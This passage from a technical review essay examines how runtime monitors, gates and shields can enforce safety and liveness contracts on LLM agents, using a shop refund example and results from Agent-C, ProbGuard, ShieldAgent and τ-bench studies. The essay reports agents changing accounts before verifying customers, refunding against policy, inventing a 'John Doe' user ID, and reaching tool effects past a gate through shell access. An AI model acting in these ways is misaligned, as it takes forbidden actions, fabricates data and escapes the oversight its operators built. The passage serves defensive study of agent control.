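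The skill files had an uneven effect on compliance. They reduced the share of tasks in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made a change before verifying the customer from 41.7% to 15.6%, but its task success also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. Models that already reliably verified customers gained nothing.

Lim and colleagues then gave the standard agent a single enforced rule: the software intercepts any change that the agent attempts before a successful identity check, and tells the agent to verify first. They left everything else to the model. The results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the right documents were:

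| Agent | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| One rule on tool calls | 0.0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

None of the 467 changes went through before verification, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without the rule. The test was small, with one model and one run per task, and the standard agent had broken the rule in only about four tasks. The result also doesn't refute the case for programs on predictable work, because nobody could easily have written down the steps for these tasks beforehand. They took an average of 9.5 tool calls, and the agent had to find some of the tools in the bank's documents during the conversation. The rule more than doubled the cost per task, which Lim and colleagues attribute to longer runs when the agent has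 to go back and verify the customer.

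## Which contracts can be enforced while the agent runs?

The bank's rule about identity checks was easy to enforce because the software only had to refuse some calls. The shop can enforce its approval rule the same way, but refusing calls can't make an agent send an email. Between 1985 and 2010, computer scientists worked out much of what a monitor can and can't enforce on ordinary programs, and most of their answers also apply to agents.

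### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. For a contract K, which is a set of acceptable traces, the exact definitions are:

- K is a safety property if every trace outside K has a prefix that no continuation can bring back into K.
- K is a liveness property if every prefix has some continuation in K.

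The approval rule is a safety property because no continuation of trace B can satisfy it after the early refund. The email rule is a liveness property because sending one more email is enough to satisfy it after any prefix.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The shop's contract already has this form, but a single rule can also mix the two. For example, `G(refund → X email)` requires the email to be the next call after a refund. A lookup straight after the refund breaks this rule permanently. A trace that ends with the refund also breaks it, but the agent can still repair this by sending the email next.

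### Why a gate can enforce only safety

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor has access to one run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs. Suppose the shop requires that a customer's name make no difference to her refund. To check this, the monitor would need a second run that differs only in the name, and that run never took place.
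2. The monitor can't look ahead. If a prefix breaks the rule, the run might stop right there, so the monitor has to prevent that prefix even if some continuation would have satisfied the rule. A rule that the monitor enforces exactly therefore can't accept a trace while rejecting one of its prefixes.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the first limit to today's agent guardrails, which also check one run at a time.

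The email rule fails at the second step. It accepts trace A but rejects trace C, the part of trace A that ends with the refund. A monitor that can only halt the run can rule out trace C only by preventing the refund, which also prevents trace A.

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has no transition for a forbidden step, so the monitor halts any program that attempts one. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file, much like the shop's ban on outside emails after the agent has read card details. Several monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules together, because ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property.

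A gate in front of an agent's tools usually blocks the call and lets the agent continue. This doesn't help with the email rule. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers gates that can allow a call, block it or replace it with another. A gate is sound if no run it lets through breaks the contract, and transparent if it leaves unchanged any run that would have satisfied the contract without it. A gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. Ray proves that a gate can be both only if the contract is a safety property and the gate can recognize its acceptable prefixes. The proof assumes that every predicate gives the right answer.

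Ray's counterexample is nearly the same as the shop's email rule: a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate can't undo a payment once it has gone through. If the gate blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

The shop could instead enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. According to Schneider, monitors that claim to prevent information leaks do this. For the email r, though, the only safety property strict enough is a ban on all refunds, since every trace that ends with a refund breaks the rule. The shop could also require the email before the refund. A gate can enforce that, but the agent might then announce a refund and never pay it.

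Some contracts are enforceable but hard to analyze beforehand. Suppose the shop keeps one count of unused approvals and another of unused credit vouchers, both of which can go up and down. A gate can update the counts after each call and block any call that exceeds them. But Ray shows that no program can decide, for every set of rules with two such counts, whether the rules would ever block anything. A program can decide this if counts only go up and the rules compare each with a fixed limit, as in a daily cap on refunds.

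### Holding a call back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave the monitor more power. Their edit automata can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own, so a monitor can hold an action back and release it later. With such a monitor, the end of trace A looks like this:

| Agent's call | What the monitor does | Calls that take effect |
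|---|---|---|
| get_approval | passes it on | get_approval |
| refund | holds it | none |
| send_email | releases both calls | refund, send_email |

If the agent stops after proposing the refund, the monitor never releases it, so no money moves and the run satisfies the contract. Ligatti and colleagues show that if all runs are finite, an edit automaton can enforce any property that meets two mild conditions. The empty trace must satisfy the property, and a program must be able to decide whether any given trace does. Under these assumptions, the email rule is enforceable after all.

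For an agent that never stops, holding calls back can fail even in theory. If the agent always pays the next customer's refund before emailing the previous customer, an email is always outstanding, so a monitor that must keep the calls in order can never release the calls it holds.

The more common problem is that, at almost every step, the agent needs the result of one call to choose the next. Ligatti and Reddy (2010) point out that actions in the edit-automata model have no results. Even a program that reads an input and prints it falls outside the model, because the program has nothing to print while the monitor holds back the read.

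Suppose the refund tool returns a payment reference that the agent should quote in its email. While the monitor holds the refund, there is no reference. The monitor then has three options, none of them good:

- It returns nothing. The agent waits for the result while the monitor waits for the email, so the run is stuck.
- It returns an invented success message. The agent tells the customer that her money is on its way, and if the payment then fails, the email is false.
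- It tells the agent that the refund is on hold until the email goes out. This is honest, but the customer still hears about the refund before anyone has tried to pay it.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), an earlier report, includes a stricter standard called precise enforcement. In an acceptable run, the monitor has to let each action through before it considers the next. The report recommends this standard for interactive programs that need a value back before they continue, as the refund agent does. Under this standard, however, the monitor has to let the refund through before the email exists, so trace C is possible again.

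Holding works better for calls whose results the agent hardly needs. The agent rarely needs more from `send_email` than "sent", so the monitor could collect several emails and release them together. This fails if the agent has to wait for the customer's reply, since she can't answer an email she hasn't received. If the payment company supports it, the shop could split the payment tool into one call that reserves the money and returns a reference, and another that completes the payment. The monitor could then hold only the second call.

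### Deadlines and final checks

If the refund has to go through at once, the email becomes an open obligation, and no prefix can refute "eventually send the email". The shop can make the rule easier to enforce by stating when the email is due:

| Version of the rule | When a breach becomes certain | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| An email eventually follows the refund. | The run ends without one. | It has no call to block. |
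| An email is among the next three calls. | The third call is something else. | It can reserve the third call for the email. |
| An email follows within 24 hours. | The 24 hours pass. | It can't stop the clock. |
| The agent may not finish while an email is outstanding. | The agent finishes anyway. | It can refuse to let the agent finish. |

The deadlines make a violation final once they pass, so at least part of the duty becomes a safety property. *Edit Automata* explains why a limit on the number of steps doesn't turn the whole duty into one. If the agent stops one call after the refund without sending the email, it could still have met the deadline by continuing. The shop therefore has to decide whether an early stop counts as a breach. If it does, the shop still needs a final check.

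Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a deadline in steps by halting the program before the step that would miss it. If the monitor halts the shop's agent before a wrong third call, the agent never misses the deadline, but the customer never gets her email. A deadline in seconds is a safety property that no such monitor can enforce, because time passes even after the program has stopped. The monitor can only raise an alarm or act before the time runs out.

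A check at the end of the session, like the one Li and colleagues use in VIGIL, catches every missing email, but only after the money has gone. If the agent has to ask the software before finishing, the software can refuse while the agent can still send the email. This doesn't help if the agent crashes or reaches its call limit, because it then never asks to finish.

### Who sends the missing email?

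Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent enforces contracts through prompts and restrictions. If a contract requires a particular tool as the next action after a trigger, ContrAgent prompts the agent to call that tool as soon as the trigger occurs and rejects any other call. If the contract only requires the action eventually, ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session.

A prompt leaves the agent free to do something useful first, such as look up the customer's address, but the model may not follow it. A restriction is firmer but still can't make the agent act. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. The refund agent could likewise stop when the email is the only call it is still allowed to make.

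The monitor can also send the email itself. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors that must return a result for every action can enforce all safety properties and some liveness properties. In the shop, the monitor could execute the refund, send a standard email, and only then return the payment reference to the agent. If the agent had also planned to send an email, the customer would receive two, so it is better for the monitor to wait until the end of the run and send the email only if the agent has not.

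This no longer depends on the model, but the monitor must be able to perform the required action. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may lack a secret key that an action needs. It may also be unable to write a suitable message. A template can tell the customer that the shop has refunded $30, but not why it refused the other $60. The shop could therefore prompt the agent after the refund, remind it when it tries to finish, and use the template only as a last resort.

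### Dead ends

Even when a monitor can act, a run can reach a dead end, where the gate has allowed every step so far but no action can now fulfil the agent's obligations. This happened to the agent that read card details, paid the refund and was then forbidden to email the customer.

Other dead ends depend on results that the agent doesn't control. While an email is still owed, the contract is only "currently violated", but repairing it may require the mail server to accept a message. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) classifies actions by how much control the monitor has over them. It builds on earlier work that separated actions a monitor can suppress or insert from those it can only observe. In the shop, the monitor can block a refund, but it can't control whether an email arrives.

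We can treat such a case as a game between the agent, which chooses the calls, and the environment, which chooses the results. A contract is realizable if the agent has a strategy that satisfies it whatever results come back.

Suppose the supervisor has approved a customer's refunds, refund calls always succeed, and the software ends the run after a fixed number of calls. An email counts only if the mail server returns "sent" rather than "bounced". The agent loses if the run ends with no delivered email after its last refund. We can solve this game by working backwards:

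- With no calls left and an email outstanding, the agent has lost.
- With one call left, the agent can send the email, but the environment can return "bounced", so this position is lost too.
- With two or more calls left, the environment can bounce every email, so the agent can't guarantee a win.

Every position after a refund is therefore lost. The contract is still realizable, but only because the agent can refuse to pay anyone. If the shop also required the agent to pay every approved refund, the contract would be unrealizable.

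Real mail servers are less hostile. Suppose that once an address has accepted a message, it accepts every later message in the same run. The agent can now email the customer to say that it is handling her case. If the email bounces, it pays nothing. If the email arrives, it pays the refund and sends the confirmation. This takes three calls. The gate can guarantee that a winning route remains by following this table, in which "calls left" includes the one the agent is about to make:

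| Confirmation outstanding? | Has the address accepted an email? | Calls left | What the gate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | any number | everything except a refund |
| No | Yes | 1 | everything except a refund |
| No | Yes | 2 or more | everything |
| Yes | Yes | 2 or more | everything |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | only the email |

The agent could still stop before the last call, so the software also needs a fallback, such as the template email.

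### Shields and the least restrictive gate

A gate that follows such a table is called a shield, and engineers compute it from a model of the system before the run. They start with all the positions in which the contract can still be satisfied. They then remove every position from which no available call is certain to lead to a remaining position, and repeat until there are none left to remove. During the run, the shield blocks any call that could lead to a removed position.

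Supervisory control, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems such as factories, uses a similar calculation. It divides events into those a supervisor can disable and those it can't. The aim is the least restrictive supervisor, which disables an event only if allowing it could make a breach unavoidable. The table above is least restrictive in this sense. A ban on all refunds would also prevent a missing email, but it would block refunds the agent could safely pay.

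The email rule has no least restrictive gate unless the shop sets a limit on calls. Without a limit, and with an address that works, a gate could force the email after ten other calls. A gate that forces it after eleven also works and is less restrictive. Allowing one more call always gives a less restrictive gate that works, but a gate that never forces the email lets the agent postpone it forever.

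The larger difficulty is the model that a shield needs. This model must list a finite set of positions and the results that each call can have in each one, and the shield must always be able to tell correctly which position the run is in. Ray notes that agents, however, make calls with unbounded data, and that some of their rules need a fallible judge. Model checking can handle richer rules about time than current agent monitors, which Dantas and colleagues describe as giving only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. But the number of states becomes unmanageable in tasks of realistic size.

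If the shop will accept a small risk in exchange for fewer blocked calls, it also has to know how the agent reacts to a block. With a complete model, the shop can calculate when to block. In a two-step example that Ray solves exactly, with a 5% limit on unsafe runs, a gate that uses the whole history has a cost of 0.551, compared with 1.137 for one that applies a fixed threshold. But runs recorded without a gate can't supply such a model. Ray describes two systems that behave identically until a gate blocks something, after which one stops and the other tries a new violation.

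Ray also ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With a more lenient gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behavior. But language models can vary from run to run even without a gate, so this follows only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its earlier run exactly.

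However, an operator may not need to model everything. The shop's table treats every call by the agent as possible and assumes nothing about what customers write. It does rely on assumptions about what the refund and email tools can return, especially that a working address keeps working. That is a reasonable assumption, but the customer's mailbox could fill up between the first email and the confirmation. The shop would then have to fall back on a repair duty, such as telling the supervisor to phone her.

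## Where do enforcement systems step in, and how?

In theory, a monitor acts after the agent proposes a call and before the call takes effect. Working systems can also step in while the model is still writing the call, when the result comes back, or when the agent tries to finish.

| Point of intervention | What the software can prevent | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| While the model writes a call | Malformed or forbidden calls, before the model spends more text on them | Control over how the model generates text |
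| Before the call executes | The call's effect | The connection between the model and its tools |
| Before the result reaches the model | Hidden instructions or confidential data that would influence later steps | The path by which results come back |
| When the agent tries to finish | An ending with a duty still open | The ability to keep the run going |

For payments, the check before execution matters most because it is the last chance to stop the transfer. This check can also protect the agent's task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes wrong database changes that give no error but leave the agent unable to complete its task.

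The check on results matters most for customers' messages, which may contain hidden instructions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) limits its proofs to systems in which the monitor allows a read before the untrusted content reaches the model. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, has its checker process every result before the surrounding software returns a reference to it.

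### How Agent-C regenerates a forbidden call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks calls as the model generates them and checks the whole trace when the agent tries to finish. Its two main predicates are `Before` and `After`. The shop's contract would look roughly like this:

```
Before( refund(order = o, amount = m), True,
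        a: get_approval(order = p, amount = n),
        output(a) == "granted" && o == p && m == n )

After(  refund(order = o), True,
        send_email(order = p), o == p )
```

`True` means the rule applies to every refund. A `Before` rule can use the result of the earlier call, here "granted", but an `After` rule can't use the result of the later call, so an email that bounces still satisfies the rule.

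Rules can also query the tools' state through read-only functions that the tools' developers provide. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card wanted the refund sent to a PayPal account. The policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal, although its instructions included the policy. With Agent-C, a rule compared the refund's payment method with the one on record, and the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

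With an open-weight model, which the operator can run on its own machines, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and has the model write it again.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C reads any tool state that the rules need.
3. It adds the call to the trace and asks an SMT solver whether any continuation satisfies the whole contract.
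4. If the solver finds one, the call executes. Otherwise, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name and has the model try again.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, the model gets an error message.

The solver checks all the rules together, so it would block the refund in the earlier example where the agent has read card details and may no longer send the email that the refund requires. But it checks only that a good ending exists, not that the agent can bring it about. If the rest of the run depends on the supervisor's approval, the solver can assume that she grants it.

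Commercial providers don't reveal the probability of every possible next token, so Agent-C can't rewind their models in this way. It waits for a complete call, applies the same check and, if the call fails, sends the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model:

| | Rewinding | Sending the prompt again |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant runs | 100% | 100% |
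| Retail tasks completed | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| Airline tasks completed | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Discarded tokens per model request, retail | 18 | 257 |
| Discarded tokens per model request, airline | 23 | 498 |

Rewinding made retries more efficient but no safer, since both versions check each call before it executes. In the published algorithm, even the rewinding version checks the contract only after the model has finished writing the call. The shop could therefore prevent the same refunds with an ordinary gate in front of its tools, whichever model it uses.

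### What Agent-C's 100% means

The main tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Kamath and colleagues added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of runs that followed the policy, and utility is the share of ordinary tasks completed without a violation.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
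|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors to both models. The conformance figures without Agent-C also depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Claude followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones, so a benchmark with fewer adversarial tasks would have given a much higher average.

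The utility figures, which come from the paper's abstract, don't match its detailed results. Weighted by the number of tasks, the detailed results show utility rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, still a gain of about three points for each. Qwen3-32B gained much more, rising from 25.5% to 53.3% on retail tasks.

A gate that refuses every forbidden call will score 100% if it works at all, so the conformance result mainly shows that the software does what Kamath and colleagues designed it to do. The guarantee also has several limits:

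- It covers the rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote by hand from the benchmark's policies. If they mistranslated a policy, Agent-C enforces the mistranslation.
- Some rules require the customer's confirmation. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records it in the trace. If the model can call this tool freely, it could record a confirmation that the customer never gave.
- It assumes that no other process changes the tools' state.
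- The proof covers only runs that end with every duty fulfilled. If the refund agent pays and then stops without sending the email, Agent-C marks the run as an error, but the customer still doesn't hear from the shop.

### Predicting a violation

Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If it is still away when the ten minutes run out, it breaks the rule without making a call that an enforcement system could block. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the risk of a violation in advance.

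ProbGuard, earlier called Pro2Guard, learns from recorded runs. It describes each moment of a run by whether a few predicates are true, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and counts how often one combination follows another. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, a probability of 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, which ProbGuard uses to calculate the chance that the run stays safe. If that chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

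Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest stopping threshold, about 87% of runs were neither unsafe nor completed, so ProbGuard made the robot safe mostly by keeping it from completing tasks. Warnings worked better. Compared with having no monitor, they reduced unsafe runs by 65% and completed tasks by 20%, though one run in seven was still unsafe. Dantas and colleagues cite this 65% reduction when they call runtime monitoring the most mature form of enforcement.

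Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system, which doesn't use a language model. It warned of the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But at the threshold that gave this figure, it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the only threshold without false alarms, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest of these was too late to be useful.

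The statistical guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated chance of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true chance, with 95% confidence. By the paper's analysis, the household models need at least 530 runs to meet the stronger version of this standard, but the experiments used 30 per task. The guarantee also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current values of the predicates. If the refund agent behaves differently after two refusals and no predicate records refusals, the estimates will be wrong.

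A deterministic monitor needs no such assumption about the agent. If its predicates are correct and every call passes through it, it blocks every unapproved refund. But it can't predict whether the agent will send the email on time. ProbGuard can turn a deadline into a countdown, so the shop could use it to remind the agent whenever past runs suggest that the email is likely to be late.

### Rules with weights

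*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a system for agents that use websites, uses probabilities to express how much each rule counts. It uses GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents and write them in temporal logic. It groups the rules that apply to each action into a "probabilistic rule circuit" and learns each rule's weight from labeled examples.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent uses language models and other tools to decide which predicates are true. It then compares acting with not acting, giving each option a probability proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules it satisfies. The action passes if its probability is at least that of not acting, with a margin the operator can adjust.

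Suppose the shop has two rules, "no refund without approval" with weight 2 and "refund customers whose parcel arrived broken" with weight 3. A customer with a broken parcel asks for a refund, and nobody has approved it. Refunding her satisfies only the second rule, and refusing satisfies only the first:

```
refund       e³ / (e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73
no refund    e² / (e³ + e²) ≈ 0.27
```

The refund goes through without approval. Chen and colleagues weight the extracted rules because some may be wrong, and enforcing them all strictly could cause many false alarms. Weighting makes sense for doubtful rules, but the shop would want its approval rule enforced strictly.

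ShieldAgent correctly classified about 91% of recorded runs, including runs under attack, compared with 83% for the best earlier system that Chen and colleagues tested. It raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe runs and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. It took more than 30 seconds per run.

Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent give feedback to an agent as it worked in six web environments. The share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for software developers, and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map service. ShieldAgent probably missed some of the remaining violations, and the agent may not have followed its feedback on others.

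### After the monitor finds a violation

A gate can do more than refuse a call, but it loses many of its options once an effect is irreversible. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, uses "commit point" for the moment after which the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. An email reaches this point when the tool hands it over for delivery.

| Response | Before the effect | After an irreversible effect |
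|---|---|---|
| Block | Prevents the effect | Can prevent only further effects |
| Explain and retry | The agent can look for a permitted way | The agent can only try to repair the damage |
| Substitute | The software makes a permitted call instead | The software can only add a repair, such as a correction email |
| Ask a person | The person decides whether the call goes ahead | The person decides how to repair the damage |
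| Roll back | The software discards a change it has held back | Impossible |
| Stop the run | The effect never happens | Prevents further damage, but also any repair by the agent |

The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but this isn't a rollback, because she has to agree.

Rollback works well for files. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that applies a change to a copy only the agent can see. The agent can keep working while the monitor gathers more evidence, as long as the monitor decides before the change has any visible effect outside. If the monitor refuses the change, it must tell the agent, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the change had happened.

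But telling the agent about a refusal can help an attacker, because an error message such as "refunds over $100 need approval" may reveal the limits. This is why the main security results in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* assume that the model can't observe refusals at all. That would be impractical for the shop, whose agent has to explain to customers why they aren't getting a refund. The shop could instead give the agent a general reason and keep the details in its own log.

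Asking a person for approval works only if the run waits for the answer. Khan tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, other actions from the same step continued during the pause. For example, if the model requests a refund and an email in the same step, the refund may wait for the supervisor while the email tells the customer that her money is on its way. If the supervisor then refuses the refund, the email can't be recalled.

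Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph, one of these frameworks. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later steps did. So an operator can avoid the problem by giving each consequential action its own step.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. In tasks that Khan wrote to test this, GPT-4o combined a sensitive call with another call 14% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 4% of the time. The other calls only read data, so these rates don't measure how often harm would result. On τ-bench, models made their changes one at a time.

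Stopping a run has a similar problem. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running in a separate thread could finish after the framework had reported the run as canceled. In some, an action could also take effect after a reported timeout. If the refund tool times out in this way and the agent tries again, the customer may get two refunds.

### Conditions for reliable enforcement

All these systems depend on complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action passes through the monitor. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) repeats three classic requirements for such a monitor: the system must consult it on every access, it must be tamperproof, and it must be small enough to verify. If the refund agent can also run shell commands, it might contact the payment company directly, bypassing any gate on the `refund` tool.

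*Kairos* closes this gap by isolating the agent and monitoring all its input and output on the host machine, whatever tool it uses. However, the monitor may have to work out from a network request that the agent is refunding order 17, whereas a gate on the tool gets the order number as an argument. The shop could use both, with the gate checking refunds and the isolation blocking every other route to the payment company.

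The monitor also has to record harmless calls. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that the monitor must observe the whole run, even where it never intervenes, because later decisions depend on earlier events. If the gate misses a call to `get_approval`, it will block a refund that the supervisor approved.

The gate also needs up-to-date information. While the agent waits for approval, an employee might refund the same order by hand, so the gate should check the order again just before the payment. Even then, the employee could act between the check and the payment, unless the payment system performs both as a single operation.

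The record of the agent's own calls can go out of date too. *Metis* (2026) requires a final result for every accepted call, even after an error, a cancellation or a restart. This keeps calls from staying open forever, but a final result of "timed out" doesn't prove that no money moved. Khan proposes an external gate, SoundGate, which recognizes a repeated request and doesn't execute it twice. Provided that every action went through it, SoundGate prevented every violation Khan had found in the six frameworks, and it added about a millisecond per change.

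Finally, the monitor has to put simultaneous calls in order, or two refunds sent at once may both pass on the same approval. *Agenra* avoids this by using up the approval before the tool runs, so none is left for the second refund. If the first refund then fails, the shop can restore the approval, but only after confirming with the payment company that the customer didn't receive the money.

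## Does the agent still finish its task when a contract is enforced?

When a gate blocks an unapproved refund, it protects the shop's money, but the customer may still be owed the refund. To finish the task, the agent has to get approval and try again. Some published results suggest that agents rarely manage this, while others show agents finishing more tasks with a gate than without one.

### Measuring success under enforcement

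Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, use four measures:

- The *success rate* is the share of tasks that end in the correct final state.
- The *safe success rate* is the share that end correctly without any violation along the way.
- The *unsafe success rate* is the difference between the two.
- The *recovery rate* covers only runs in which something blocked or rejected an action, and is the share of those runs that still end correctly.

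Suppose 100 customers are each owed a refund. Without a gate, the agent finishes 70 cases correctly, but in 20 of those it pays before getting approval. The shop adds a gate to enforce the approval rule. The gate blocks the agent in those 20 cases and in 10 others that would have failed anyway, and the agent recovers in 6 of the 30. The last column shows a worse gate, which also blocks the agent in 10 cases where it was following the rules. The agent recovers in 2 of those 10.

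| | No gate | Accurate gate | Gate with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 70 | 56 | 48 |
| Safe success | 50 | 56 | 48 |
| Unsafe success | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery | – | 6 of 30 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The accurate gate lowers success by 14 points but raises safe success by 6, so it looks harmful if only success, the first row, is considered. Apart from chance variation, a gate that blocks only real violations can't lower safe success, because it never interrupts a run that would have been safe. Safe success falls only if false alarms prevent more safe successes than recovery adds.

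### Right result, wrong procedure

Unsafe successes seem to be common. Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex to check 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full reward on τ²-bench, and found that the model broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). Across all 140 of the model's runs, they found 30 cases in which it skipped a check and 11 in which it did arithmetic in its text instead of calling the required calculator. o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without the required authentication.

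However, 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's runs were of a single rule, which forbids writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call. GPT-4.1 broke this rule 29 times and o4-mini never did. It is unclear how much of the 83% would remain without this rule. A language model judged all these runs, so some verdicts may be wrong.

Xiao and colleagues scored 4,464 τ²-bench traces with deterministic contracts for 37 policy rules. They counted a task as reliably completed only if the agent got the right result in all four tries, and then checked whether all four tries also followed the rules. These are the results for Claude 3.7:

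| Domain | Right result in all four tries | Also no violations | No violations, leaving out the rule on text with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

The zeros come entirely from that one rule, which Claude broke in 97–99% of the runs that reached the right result. Without that rule, the gap almost disappears in retail but is still ten points in airlines and six in telecom. Other models have large gaps for different reasons. In telecom, o4-mini's score fell from 26.3% to 12.3%, and in 46% of its successful runs it acted before looking up the customer's data usage. The contracts leave out any rule that depends on facts in the benchmark's database, so they miss some violations.

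The rule about text can prevent false promises. If the refund agent writes "your money is on its way" in the same message as the refund call, and the call fails, the customer has been misled. But the rule also forbids "I'll look up your order now". A gate that enforced it would interrupt nearly every run by Claude 3.7, mostly to block harmless messages.

### A verifier with little effect on success

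Sah and colleagues tested enforcement on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three architectures:

- *Tool-Calling* executes whatever call the model proposes.
- *Triad* has the same model play three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the call, and a verifier approves or rejects it.
- *Triad-Safety* also gives the verifier the benchmark's policy rules.

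Each task is run three times, for a total of 2,970 runs. After a rejection, the actor receives the verifier's reason and tries again, but if the verifier rejects three proposals in a row, the software lets the third one through. A separate script checks each run for three kinds of violation: acting before an identity check, making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, and using made-up data such as a false user ID.

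| Model and domain | Success, Tool-Calling | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Tool-Calling | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of violations, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without the verifier, and Triad-Safety never lowered it. Total success changed by at most 3.4 points. The agents performed poorly on these tasks and broke the rules in nearly all the ones they completed, so there was little safe success to lose.

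Both verified architectures used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling. Triad used about as many as Triad-Safety, so most of the extra tokens came from the additional model calls for planning and checking rather than from the policy rules.

The 94%, measured for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, is hard to interpret. Sah and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of runs and in another as a share of proposed calls. With Triad-Safety, that model completed 72 of 345 retail runs with a violation, so at least 72 bad calls got past the verifier. If these were 6% of all bad calls, the verifier must have blocked about 1,150 others, or more than seven for each of the 157 interventions reported for this setting.

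The verifier and the script were probably checking for different things. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. A verifier might not have helped, because the paper's prompt requires the verifier to approve every tool that searches for a user ID.

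The rule about third proposals made little difference. Only 28 runs ever reached three rejections in a row, and only one of those succeeded.

Sah and colleagues blame the agents' weak recovery, but their recovery rates are close to the agents' ordinary success rates:

| Triad-Safety | All runs that succeeded | Runs that succeeded after a policy rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 23.3% | 20.9% |
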